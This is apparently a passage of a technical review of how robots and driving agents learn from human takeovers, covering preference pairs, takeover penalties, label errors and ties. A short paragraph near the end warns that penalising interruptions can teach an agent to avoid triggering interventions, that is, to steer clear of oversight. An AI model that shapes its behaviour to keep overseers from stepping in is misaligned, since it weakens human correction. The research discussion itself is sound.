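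Randomly reversing which side counted as better reduced success by 27 points relative to the full method, so the order within the pairs clearly matters. The six-point lead over cloning is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors over 200 trials. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because cloning used only the takeovers for its further training, while the score used the demonstrations again.

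A score can also be used without nudging. When the software drew five chunks from the frozen policy and executed the one with the highest score, the success rate was 92 per cent. This method can't overshoot, because the policy itself produces every candidate.

Another weakness of takeover pairs is that a person always produced one action and a machine the other. Any network that learns to compare them can therefore tell them apart by style, such as the smoothness of the motion, without learning which is better for the task. Tang and colleagues designed their network to score each time step separately, partly to make such patterns harder to use. When they let it relate the steps of a chunk to one another, success fell from 90.5 to 77 per cent. They suggest that the network relied on human style, but this is a hypothesis, since the test only compared two network designs.

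### Separate good and bad marks

When the log contains no usable pair, training can instead use actions labeled individually as good or bad. Xia and colleagues label the last ten robot actions before a takeover as bad, and demonstrations, human corrections and all other robot actions as good.

Their loss adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a language-model method named after the psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each action, it computes how much more probable the action has become since the start of the training round:

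r = log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

It compares r with z₀, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and the reference policy. Training then increases

λ_D sigmoid(r − z₀) for a good action, and λ_U sigmoid(z₀ − r) for a bad one.

Suppose z₀ is 0.1 and λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Doubling the probability of a good action gives r = 0.69 and raises its term from 0.48 to 0.64. Halving the probability of a bad action gives r = −0.69 and raises its term from 0.52 to 0.69. Neither term can exceed 1, so changing any single action's probability further soon adds little.

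Xia and colleagues' policy converts each continuous action into discrete symbols, and a loss on symbols treats −0.5 and +0.9 as equally wrong when the target is −0.6. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for this by using the distance between the policy's decoded action and the recorded one. Good actions count more when the policy is still far from them, and bad actions count more when it is still close. In the steering example, a bad mark on 0.1 counts less once the policy has moved to −0.5.

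In simulation, they fine-tuned a vision-language-action model with 50 corrected runs on each of four tasks. The average success rate was 40.5 per cent for the starting policy, 39.0 after cloning, 39.5 after weighted cloning, 43.5 with the unmodified Kahneman–Tversky loss and 48.0 with their weighted version of that loss. The rates for individual tasks are all multiples of two per cent, so there were probably 50 trials per task. If so, the weighted loss's gain of 7.5 points over the starting policy is only about 1.5 standard errors.

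DPO came last, with 37.0 per cent. Xia and colleagues made the rejected action in each pair by adding random noise to the policy's prediction, rather than using an action that a human had overridden, and they attribute the poor result to the lack of real errors. Random negatives also failed in PPL, which is consistent with that explanation. The result is therefore evidence against using invented pairs, and does not show that DPO would do poorly on pairs recorded from takeovers.

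The reference policy seems to have helped the model keep old skills. After fine-tuning on changed scenes, such as a moved target or blocks with a new texture, Xia and colleagues retested the policies on three of the original tasks. The starting policy had averaged 39.3 per cent on these tasks. Cloning reduced this to 30.7, while their method raised it to 45.3. On a real arm that placed a square block over a peg, their method succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 65 per cent for both cloning and the starting policy. When they moved the peg to new positions, their method succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, cloning in 10 per cent and the starting policy in 25 per cent.

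## Whether the human's action was the better one

Using the agent's overridden action as a negative example makes sense only if the human's action was better. A takeover is weak evidence of that, because someone who grabs the wheel is mainly deciding who should drive from now on, and only in small part what the car should do in the next tenth of a second.

### The action and the driver

Let Q_A(s, a) be the value of action a in state s if the agent drives afterwards, and Q_H(s, a) its value if the person does. Suppose the car is still some way from the obstacle and the agent proposes to hold its lane for one more step. Left alone, it would keep holding the lane and swerve too late. The supervisor grabs the wheel and jerks it to −0.6, which gets the car past with a lurch. If the car had held its lane for that one step while the supervisor got a proper grip, the swerve would have been smoother.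 The values might be:

| Action now | Driver afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Agent | Q_A(s, a_n) = 2 |
| Human's | Person | Q_H(s, a_h) = 8 |
| Agent's | Person | Q_H(s, a_n) = 9 |

The takeover was right, because 8 is more than 2. But the pair label is wrong, because with the same person driving afterwards, the agent's action was worth 9 and the human's only 8. The benefit of the takeover splits into two parts:

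Q_H(s, a_h) − Q_A(s, a_n) = [Q_H(s, a_h) − Q_H(s, a_n)] + [Q_H(s, a_n) − Q_A(s, a_n)],

or 6 = −1 + 7. The −1 comes from the change of action and the 7 from the change of driver. At ten steps per second a single action usually changes little, whereas a new driver changes everything that follows. A supervisor can therefore be right to step in almost regardless of which of the two actions was better. Models such as *MILE*, in which a person steps in once their own action is worth enough more than the one they expect from the robot, leave out the change of driver.

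The pair label can also be true when the takeover was a mistake. Suppose the agent is halfway through a narrow gap that it can handle, and an uneasy supervisor takes over and brakes. Letting the agent finish was worth 7 and braking is worth 6, so the supervisor should not have intervened. But the supervisor could not have steered through the gap, so continuing with the supervisor at the wheel was worth only 5. The label is true because braking was better than continuing once the supervisor was driving.

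Whether a label is true can also depend on how the agent drives after the action. If the jerk to −0.6 followed by the agent's current driving is worth 3, the label in the first example is true for the agent as it drives now (3 against 2) but false for an agent that has learned to drive like the person (8 against 9). The log shows only one of these values, the outcome of the human's action followed by the human's driving.

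### How often the human's action scores higher

In a simulator, researchers can estimate the missing values. Teegavarapu and colleagues used the true reward for each of their three manipulation tasks to train a reference policy and value function. They then scored the human's and the robot's actions at the same state, assuming that the reference policy would take over after either one. Because the same policy follows both actions, the difference in score reflects only the choice of action.

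The human's action scored higher than the agent's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The data came from eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, and included about 40,000 steps under human control.

The true share of pairs in which the human's action was better may be somewhat higher than the measured share. The reference values come from a trained network, and a single action changes them so little that errors in the network can reverse the order of two actions. Random errors pull the measured share towards 50 per cent. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with assuming that every pair label is correct.

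Ordinary preference data would reveal such an error rate. If people compared the same two actions many times and chose the better one 60 per cent of the time, the preference loss would be lowest when the better action's score was higher by log(0.6/0.4)/β, or about 0.41/β. In a takeover log, the human's action is always labelled the better one, because the developer builds the pair that way. Training on the same loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the two scores, and the log can't be used to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

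Whole takeovers were not reliably good either. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how far each one moved the robot towards its goal per step, on a scale where 1 is close to expert speed. The score was below 1 in 83.0 per cent of takeovers and negative in 30.1 per cent, meaning the robot ended further from the goal than it started. Those takeovers were not necessarily mistakes, since the robot might have done even worse by itself.

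They also estimated how long the task would take after a given action, relative to the best action in that state. The ratio averaged 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for actions in ordinary demonstrations. People seem to control a robot less well when they take over partway through than when they start from the beginning. The exact ratios warrant some caution because a delay of a few steps near the goal can double or triple the remaining time.

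### Comparing whole continuations

If a takeover mainly expresses a preference about what happens afterward, it is natural to compare what the human did next with what the agent would have done. Wang and Fitzgerald did this in a study of 876 corrections by 120 people. They knew the robot's remaining plan, so they could pair each corrected path with the path it replaced.

Pairs of matched points along the two paths identified the person's goal far better than pairs of whole trajectories, which compare only average scores. The error was 0.073 with matched points and 0.703 with whole trajectories, though the second figure is uncertain (±0.354 over 30 training runs). Matching also supplies 30 comparisons per correction instead of one. It helped much less when the score was a simple weighted sum of features, with errors of 1.574 for matched points and 1.704 for whole trajectories.

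A matched pair ranks a point on the person's path above a point on the robot's path after the paths diverge, whereas a takeover pair ranks two actions from the same state. The low error supports learning from where a correction leads, but it doesn't show that the correction's first action was better than the robot's.

Wang and Fitzgerald also built pairs from the robot's behaviour before the takeover, which contain no human action. One version assumes that the behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment ranks above the next. Another assumes that it improves up to an unknown peak and then gets worse, and estimates the peak during training. Comparing only neighbouring moments gave goal-inference errors of 0.159 for the steady decline and 0.239 for the peak. Comparing every earlier moment with every later one raised the errors to 0.216 and 0.500.

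These pairs were more useful for predicting when a person would take over. A second network received up to ten seconds of learned scores and predicted the time left until the takeover.

| Source of the pairs | Goal-inference error | Forecasting error, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned path, matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Corrected against planned path, whole trajectories | 0.703 | 1.12 |
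| Earlier against later moments, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Earlier against later moments, peak then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 |

With two separate scores, one trained on matched points and one on the steady decline, the combined model was among the best on both tests. It also worked about as well for participants whose corrections were not in the training data. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores, forecasts got worse for every kind of pair except matched points, so how a score changes over time helps predict a takeover.

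The forecasting result is less surprising than it looks, because training pushes the score down at every step until the takeover, which makes it close to a countdown. Taken literally, the steady decline also implies that a robot that has carried an object most of the way is worse off than when it started. The test gave the model the true goal and used only trajectories that ended in a takeover, so it didn't measure whether the model could predict if anyone would intervene. Because Wang and Fitzgerald trained no policy on these scores, nobody knows yet whether a robot that followed them would need fewer corrections.

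The pairs from before the takeover do fit the finding that people react to stalled progress. In these pairs, the fault lies in what the agent did in the seconds that led to the takeover, not in a proposal the robot never carried out.

### Clumsy, late and needless takeovers

How well a person controls a robot can change within a single task. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded people hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Their actions were consistent while they picked up the knot and inconsistent where the task needed precision. HG-DAgger, which copies takeover actions, learned this task quickly, but its success rate later fell to 40 per cent as more poor corrections entered the data.

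Zhao and colleagues' own method, SiLRI, held a success rate of 100 per cent on this task after 60 minutes. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the human actions and requires that

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s),

where π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) the average human action, σ(s) the spread of human actions in that state and κ a constant. Where people act consistently, the robot has to stay close to them. Where they don't, it has more freedom to follow values learned from a task reward. A person can be consistently wrong, of course, and a wide spread may only mean that there are several good ways to do the task. The method also needs the reward that takeover learning often tries to avoid.

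In another task, which involved pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. Averaged over one training run with each operator, HG-DAgger reached 63 per cent after an hour, with a lower confidence bound of about 40, while SiLRI stayed around 74 per cent. Two runs are too few for a firm estimate of the effect of skill. None of these experiments trained on pairs, but if one did, the every-step rule would rank each of an operator's fumbles near the hook above whatever the policy proposed.

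The humanoid operators in *ROVE* hesitated while adjusting to the robot's pose, so their takeovers would produce pairs of the same kind. When *ROVE* moved the penalty from the end of this adjustment phase to the start of the takeover, so that the hesitation counted as part of the recovery, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65 to 50 per cent. With 20 trials per setting, that difference is only about one standard error.

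Intervention timing varies even when the same person watches the same failure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot runs, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. In a log with ten steps per second, a 3.3-second difference would move the start of the takeover by 33 steps. A rule that uses only the first step of the takeover would then attribute the same failure to a different action. Live supervisors don't know what is coming, so they could be even less consistent than these operators, who were watching recordings of known failures.

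*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a late takeover may rescue an object without preventing a dangerous contact. The human's action is then probably better than the agent's, so the preference label is correct, but it applies to a moment after the important mistake.

A cautious supervisor causes the opposite problem by stepping in at the first sign of trouble and replacing actions that would have turned out fine. According to the survey, the robot then learns little about the limits of its competence. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every minor mistake slowed training and made the policy too reliant on help. They wrote a standard procedure for their operators. This makes takeovers more uniform, but a takeover then partly reflects the procedure as well as the operator's opinion of the robot's action.

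There is less evidence on fatigue and habit. Zhang and colleagues list fatigue as one cause of inconsistent timing but did not measure it separately. Under the every-step rule, a tired supervisor who is slow to hand back control would add many needless pairs.

### Penalising the takeover and endorsing no action

If people notice trouble more reliably than they fix it, a learner can use the fact that they stepped in and ignore how well they acted afterward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does this by giving a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then training the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The human's steps stay in the data as examples of what happens after various actions, but the method doesn't label them as good.

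Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver teaches the car to slam on the brakes. A pair label teaches it that braking was better than driving on, which is true but too late to be much use. The penalty teaches it to avoid getting into that position.

This penalty, like the one in *RAPID*, applies to an action the agent carried out, so value learning can lower the estimated value of earlier actions too. The person's reaction delay therefore does less damage than it does to a preference pair. But harmless actions between the mistake and the takeover are also penalized, and the agent can correct this only by taking them on other occasions without provoking a takeover. This is one reason the method needs a lot of data.

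The agent can surpass the person when the person is better at judging actions than at carrying them out. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors that used one policy to act and a separate value function to decide when to step in. Scores are on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's performance.

| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
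|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| One-legged hopping, about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

RLIF's score depended heavily on the supervisor's judgement. With the same weak walker in control, RLIF scored 102.9 when the value function came from an expert's data, 66.8 when it came from a supervisor at 60 per cent of expert level, and 33.6 when the supervisor was at 10 per cent.

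Besides learning from weak supervisors, every method in these tests began with 10 to 50 trajectories from expert datasets, and cloning those alone scored between 44 and 65. The simulated supervisor also stepped in mainly when its own action had a clearly higher value than the agent's. At the start of those takeovers, a pair label ranking the supervisor's action above the agent's would have been true by construction. The results show that penalties have an advantage over copying when corrections are poor, but they can't show that penalties beat pairs, because no method in the comparison used pairs.

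Luo and colleagues also prove a bound. Let V* be the best achievable value, V_exp the value of the person's own control and V_ref the value of the policy behind their judgement. The trained agent's shortfall from V* is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where δ is how much worse an action must be before the person steps in, and ε measures how often the agent's action differs from the person's or from the one their judgement favours. So the agent can approach the better of the person's judgement and control. For DAgger, the corresponding bound contains only V* − V_exp. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a lower upper bound doesn't by itself prove that. The proof also assumes that people react to the value of a single action, which the evidence on stalled progress contradicts.

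With a real operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg within six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth within seven rounds, with a 95 per cent success rate. Both tasks had episodes of at most five seconds and began with five imperfect demonstrations.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to RLIF. In *MILE*'s simulated tests, where each method received only about 15 episodes' worth of takeovers, RLIF tied for first place on peg insertion but was unreliable on other tasks. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn them within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. A method that combined takeovers with a task reward also failed, so RLIF's failure is at least partly due to the number of steps reinforcement learning needs.

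Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest a different weakness. On a cabinet-opening task, the original RLIF kept up for about 3,000 steps and then got rapidly worse. They attribute this to the agent learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to direct it towards the goal, so for their main comparison they gave RLIF a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations. It still did badly at inserting a USB plug, where the robot blocked the operator's view and takeovers probably came late.

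The paper's method, GAINS, keeps the reward of −1 before each takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. Humans time their takeovers inconsistently, so the same action sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes doesn't. GAINS therefore learns a distribution of possible total rewards for each action instead of one average. During training it samples several actions and takes the one with the best results in the lower part of its distribution. On two real tasks it reached a success rate above 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes. Penalising takeovers can therefore work well when a separate reward identifies the goal.

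Such a reward can again make it hard to separate the effect of an action from the effect of who was in control. Suppose the person completes the task 30 steps after the agent's last mistake. With GAINS's discount factor of 0.97, adding up the discounted rewards in the log gives that mistake a value of −1 + 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about +3, although the success came from the person's actions. Learners that estimate the next state's value from the agent's own next action are less prone to this error. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a system called TORL-VLA that addresses it by not crediting the policy's earlier actions with success that comes after a takeover.

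The same survey discusses Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 requirement that learning should make an agent neither seek nor avoid interruptions. RLIF deliberately drops the second condition and trains the agent to avoid them. This improves the agent's behavior if people step in only when something is wrong. But if they also step in out of habit or nervousness, the agent learns to avoid whatever makes them nervous, or to behave in ways that give them no occasion to intervene.

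### Better, not best

The main defence of the pair remains that the human's action only has to be better than the agent's, not the best possible. A human action that makes the task take three times as long as necessary can still be the better one if the agent's action would make it take four times as long. Many of the clumsy corrections above could therefore yield correct labels.

How often the human's action is better depends on how bad the agent is. In the driving experiments by Peng and colleagues, licensed drivers supervised networks that started with no driving skill, so nearly any sensible steering would have been an improvement. In the tests of predictive preference learning that showed the agent's proposals to be useful negative examples, the supervisor was a trained network that drove well. Preference pairs have thus succeeded most clearly where the human side was most likely to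 be better. Teegavarapu and colleagues, by contrast, used simulated supervisors that succeeded about 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Their method, which treats corrections as hints for exploration, learned faster there than other methods, including proxy value propagation.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared states with and without takeovers and found that the agent's action was hardly any worse in the states where people took over, even though people choose when to step in. People stepped in when the agent's driving as a whole was failing, which is a reason to change the driver but is little evidence about the agent's next action.

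The defence also weakens as the policy improves. At the states where people had intervened, the fully trained policies' actions scored at least as high as the human ones. A pair from late in training may therefore rank a worse action above a better one, and training on it would then move the policy toward the worse action. Mo and colleagues reduce a pair's influence once the current policy's action scores as well as the human's, which limits this damage if the learned values are accurate.

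Comparing action chunks instead of single actions brings the label closer to the judgement the person made. The label may still be false, since nearly a third of the takeovers in the eight-person study reduced progress on the task. In a simulator, researchers could check the label by returning to the start of each takeover and letting the agent continue, but Teegavarapu and colleagues report no such test.

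## What the label does when several actions were acceptable

A pair can mislead training even when the human's action was good, because the displaced action may have been good too. An *acceptable action* is one the person would have let the agent take, and a *tie* is a pair whose displaced action was acceptable. One action in a tie may still be slightly better than the other. If the human's steering of −0.6 is slightly smoother than the agent's −0.5, the label is true, but training gives it the same weight as a label that separates a safe pass from a crash.

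### Four kinds of tie

Some ties are between separate options, as when the supervisor steers −0.6 to pass an obstacle on the left while the agent proposes 0.6 to pass on the right, or when a robot arm can grasp an object from either side. Others are between two values from one continuous range, such as −0.6 and −0.5, which take the car along almost the same route. Ties also come from personal style, since a supervisor who likes to brake early and one who likes to steer round at speed would each overrule driving that the other accepts. During a takeover, the agent may also propose almost exactly what the person is doing, such as −0.58 while the person steers −0.6, and the log still yields a pair.

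How often ties occur depends on what prompts people to act. If a person took over only because the agent's current proposal was bad, and did so at once, the first step of a takeover would rarely be a tie. Some simulated supervisors follow such a rule. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, they step in with a set probability, such as 95 per cent, when their own action is worth more than the agent's by a fixed margin. *MILE* uses a softer margin:

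P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_n)] − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, E is the average over the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. If both sides are equally good, the probability of a takeover is 50 per cent when c = 0 and 2.3 per cent when c = 2.

Supervisors who respond to any difference produce far more ties. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) contrasts a teacher who steps in whenever the student acts differently with one who tolerates the student's action unless the teacher could do better by a margin ε. A teacher of the first type who always passes left would interrupt every pass on the right. Li and colleagues, whose definition of acceptable actions underlies the one above, use a simulated teacher that corrects the learner every second step if the learner's action is more than 0.2 away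 from its own. With such a teacher, even the first step of a takeover can be a tie between two routes.

Real supervisors may do something similar unintentionally. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the people in their study often had a different solution in mind from the one the robot was learning, such as a left-side grasp instead of a right-side one, because they couldn't see the whole policy. That would explain why the trained policies' actions scored at least as high as the human ones, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Clumsy human actions aimed at the same grasp would also explain it.

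Even when the supervisor is prompt and attentive, the human's and agent's actions at the first step of a takeover can both be acceptable and differ only in personal style. For example, a cautious supervisor may take over because they think fast driving is bad. The resulting preference pair is accurate for that supervisor but not for a bolder one.

Labelling every step of a takeover makes the other kinds of pair common too, because every step after the first produces a pair whatever the agent proposes. While the car is still in front of the obstacle, the agent may propose passing it on the other side. Once the person has brought the car onto clear road, both will steer nearly straight. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* notes that, as training goes on, the agent's current action nearly matches the human's in a growing share of the stored takeover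 states.

### How fitted scores average the labels

In proxy value propagation, an action that gets both labels in the same state ends up with their average. If it appears n_h times as the human action (+1) and n_d times as the displaced one (−1), then, leaving temporal-difference learning aside, its fitted score is

Q = (n_h − n_d)/(n_h + n_d).

Suppose a log has 40 entries from the state in front of the obstacle. In 30 of them, people steer −0.6 while the agent proposes 0.1. In the other 10, they steer 0.6 while the agent proposes −0.6.

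| Steering | Times human | Times displaced | Fitted score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | passes safely |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | passes safely |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30 | −1 | crash |

People passed on the left three times as often as on the right, yet the agent learns to pass on the right. This mistake is harmless. But suppose that in another log people always pass on the left, and the agent proposes 0.6, a right-hand pass, ten times while they are in control. The right-hand pass then scores −1, the same as driving into the obstacle. The score depends on how often an action appeared on each side of a pair, so an action that people never demonstrated cannot get a positive label.

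The labels cause a different problem when the agent's action matches or nearly matches the person's. If the agent proposes exactly the −0.6 that the person is steering, that action gets both labels, and its loss, (Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² = 2Q² + 2, is lowest at Q = 0. If the agent proposes −0.58 instead, the network's output would have to drop from +1 to −1 across 0.02 of the steering range. That slope is 35 times as steep as the one needed to separate −0.6 from 0.1, so a smooth network will score both −0.6 and −0.58 near zero.

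So the agent's progress lowers the score of the action it was supposed to learn. Steering −0.6 may still score well above 0.1, but the agent chooses from the whole range, and a score of zero makes it easier for an unlabelled action, such as full left, to score highest. The fixed targets limit the damage from a tie, because the scores of two fitted actions can differ by at most 2. But the scores of an action that passes safely and one that crashes also differ by 2, so the scores don't show whether the human's action was safer or just a matter of taste.

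### Why the gap between two good actions keeps growing

In the choice model, two equally good actions should have equal utility. A takeover log can't produce this result, because the human's action wins every recorded comparison. Suppose the supervisor passes on the left n times while the agent proposes passing on the right, and let d be the utility of the left pass minus that of the right. The likelihood of the log is then

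sigmoid(βd)ⁿ,

which keeps rising towards 1 as d grows and has no maximum. With β = 1, the loss per pair is 0.69 when d = 0, 0.049 when d = 3 and 0.0025 when d = 6. Training stops at some point, so the gap stays finite in practice, but its size then depends partly on how long the developer trained the model.

A false preference between two good routes doesn't necessarily do harm, since a car that always passes on the left still gets past. The preference matters if the left lane is closed and the network doesn't detect this, or if the agent could already pass on the right and now has to learn to pass on the left.

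With two supervisors who have opposite habits, each action would be the rejected one in some pairs. If one supervisor produces 30 pairs that favour the left and the other produces ten that favour the right, the loss is lowest at d = log(30/10)/β, or about 1.1/β. That gap is finite, but it only reflects how many pairs each supervisor contributed.

### The penalty on the other good option

The other good option can also suffer from a pair that isn't a tie. In the original pair, −0.6 rightly beats 0.1. Now consider a Gaussian policy that has learned to pass on the right, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its log-probability gap for this pair is

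(−1.4 × 0.6 − 0.35)/0.18 = −6.6.

The policy that steers at 0.1 and hits the obstacle has a gap of only −2.7. With β = 1, the preference loss is therefore 6.6 for the safe policy and 2.8 for the one that crashes. With β = 0.1, the losses are 1.08 and 0.84. Training moves the safe policy's mean left toward −0.6, through all the steering values that hit the obstacle.

Copying the human action has the same effect here. Apart from a constant, the cloning loss for −0.6 is 8.0 for the policy that passes on the right and 2.7 for the one that crashes. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can make −0.6 likely only by moving that peak away from 0.6.

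A policy that scores each entry in a list of actions separately behaves differently. Suppose it passes on the right (steering 0.6) with probability 0.8 and chooses the steering values −0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.1 each. Training on the original pair raises the score of −0.6 and lowers that of 0.1 by the same amount, but doesn't change the score of 0.6. Once the log-probability gap between the pair reaches 3, the policy still passes on the right with probability 0.63 and steers 0.1 with probability 0.02. In this case the pair is gentler than imitation, because cloning −0.6 to completion would have removed the right-hand pass altogether.

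That protection disappears if the human replaced the right-hand pass itself. Training the same starting policy to prefer steering −0.6 over 0.6 until the gap reaches 3 reduces the probability of passing on the right to 0.04. Steering 0.1, which leads to the crash and is not in the pair, still has a probability of 0.07, so the crash is now more likely than the second safe route.

Training can penalise other good actions even when the displaced action is left out. Li and colleagues point out that cloning an energy-based policy, which gives likely actions a low energy, typically uses actions sampled from the policy itself as negative examples. Some of those samples may be valid actions that no person ever overruled.

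### The actions that people watched and left alone

Steps on which the supervisor let the agent pass on the right would correct these errors. Logs usually contain such steps, but they never become pairs because the supervisor took no action on them. Suppose the agent proposes passing an obstacle on the right 100 times. The supervisor allows it 95 times, and takes over and passes on the left five times. The pairs show the left preferred five times, while the full record suggests that the supervisor was usually content with the right.

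Counting each of the 95 steps as a win for the right would go too far the other way. The gap would be log(5/95)/β, or −2.9/β, although the supervisor may have stayed out only because taking over is an effort. A tie is a better description, and statisticians have long had choice models that include ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two of them, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, to the training of language models. Writing d for the utility gap multiplied by β, the Rao–Kupper probabilities are

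P(win) = sigmoid(d − α),
P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) sigmoid(d − α) sigmoid(−d − α).

A larger α makes ties more likely. With α = log 3, two equally good actions tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At this α, if the left wins five times and ties 95 times, the best estimate of d is about 0.10, which is close to indifference.

The improvement comes from the tie records, not the new formula. If the log contains only wins, the likelihood under the Rao–Kupper model also keeps rising towards 1 as d grows. At d = 0, the push to widen the gap is stronger than in the ordinary model, with a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.5, because an outright win is stronger evidence of preference under the new model. A developer who switched to it and kept the usual takeover pairs would make the problem worse.

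Creating tie records from a takeover log isn't straightforward, because a step without an intervention contains only one action. In the example, the developer would have to take the left-hand pass from another visit to the same state. *MILE* instead uses the policy it is training to estimate what the person would have done. It fits the takeover formula above to every step, whether or not the person intervened, and also imitates the human actions. If people rarely intervene in a state, that limits how much better the human's action can be than the agent's.

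This estimate depends on the effort c. In the example, the supervisor takes over 5 per cent of the time, so the value inside Φ is −1.64. If c = 1.64, the two routes are equally good. If c = 1, the right-hand pass is better by 0.64, and if c = 3, the left-hand pass is better by 1.36. Takeover rates alone can't show which of these cases is true, and *MILE* sets c by hand. In its simulated tests, it did at least as well as every rival method on all four tasks. But the simulated people decided when to step in using the same formula, so the tests show how well the method works when its assumption about people is right.

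*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses both kinds of step, as constraints on the learner's value function. It reports that a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of expert control. Cai and colleagues later ran this method on their harder driving benchmark with human supervisors, where it succeeded in 1 per cent of tests after 10,000 steps, 6,900 of them under human control. Using the uninterrupted steps therefore doesn't guarantee good results, though neither experiment isolates their contribution.

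The lack of a takeover is also weak evidence of approval. In the running example, the supervisor leaves the drift of 0.1 alone for six steps before reacting, so counting every uninterrupted action as acceptable would include the mistake. Peng and colleagues write that uninterrupted steps are aligned with human preferences, but they don't label them +1. In proxy value propagation, such a step receives only the value passed back from later states. If that value is zero, and a right-hand pass has ten labels of −1 and ten uninterrupted samples of equal weight, its score rises from −1 to −0.5. This only partly corrects the score, but it avoids labeling the drift as fully approved.

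### Rules for handling ties

*Regularisation* adds a penalty that keeps scores or policies from becoming extreme. In the choice model, a penalty of (λ/2)d² makes the gap finite. With β = 1, the best d satisfies

n sigmoid(−d) = λd.

If λ = 1, a single pair between two equally good routes gives a gap of 0.4, ten pairs give 1.6 and a hundred give 3.4. The gap is now finite, but it still grows with the number of takeovers, so a tie recorded a hundred times gets a larger gap than a crash recorded once. Preference losses with a fixed target gap have a related fault, because the target is the same whether the displaced action was disastrous or nearly as good as the human's. The earlier experiments with bounded and unbounded losses can't show how much regularisation helps with ties, because regularisation also limits overshoot.

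A *distance threshold* drops pairs whose actions are close together. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives the agent's action a bad label only if

‖a_n − a_h‖² > ε,

where ε is the average squared distance in the first one or two supervised runs. Suppose half of the agent's proposals in those runs were 0.7 away from the human's steering and half were 0.1 away. Then ε = 0.25, so the rule ignores any proposal within 0.5 of the human's action. It removes the near-matches and keeps the pair of −0.6 and 0.1, as it should.

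The rule fails when the distance between two actions doesn't match the difference in their quality. A left-hand and a right-hand pass are equally good but 1.2 apart, so the rule keeps that pair by a wider margin than it keeps the crash. It would also drop a pair of −0.45 and −0.35, although the first clears the obstacle and the second doesn't. When actions come from a short list, the method counts any difference as bad. The paper's ablations change other parts of the method and keep the threshold, so they don't show how much the threshold contributes.

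A threshold on value would handle all these cases. Under the second rule in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, the teacher allows a different action unless its own control has a clearly better expected return. A developer could apply the same test to stored pairs and discard those whose two actions differ little in value. This requires a trustworthy estimate of value, which many methods use takeovers to obtain. The method of Mo and colleagues goes part of the way by weakening a pair once the current policy's action scores as well as the human's, but it relies on values learned from a task reward.

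*Dropping accepted predictions* uses evidence from the person instead. When the operator lets go, PHIL, the method of Jiang and colleagues, doesn't count the displayed plan as rejected. This removes at most one tie per takeover, though probably a common one, because people tend to let go when the agent's plan has become acceptable. An acceptable plan that appeared a second earlier, while the operator was still finishing a movement, is still labeled worse than the operator's action.

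The log contains both the accepted plan and the actions the robot executed from the same state, so the two could be recorded as a tie for a model that allows ties, such as Rao–Kupper. This would be one of the few records in a takeover log where a person had the chance to see an agent's plan and approve it. Jiang and colleagues drop the accepted plan rather than use it as a tie or a good example.

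The last reply is that people stop correcting an agent once it behaves acceptably. If the car learns to pass on the right, the supervisor leaves it alone and no new pairs appear. This limits the number of ties and, with regularisation, the gap. In the driving experiments of Cai and colleagues, people intervened less as the agent improved. Their artificial supervisor took over for a fixed ten steps at a time, and the agent still learned the task despite any ties this produced.

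But the pairs already in the log stay there. Half of every training batch in proxy value propagation comes from takeovers, so an old pair can keep training the agent away from the right-hand pass long after the supervisor has stopped objecting. If this steers the car back towards the obstacle, the supervisor has to step in again and adds another pair that favours the left. The agent may end up passing on the left only because the supervisor did so first.

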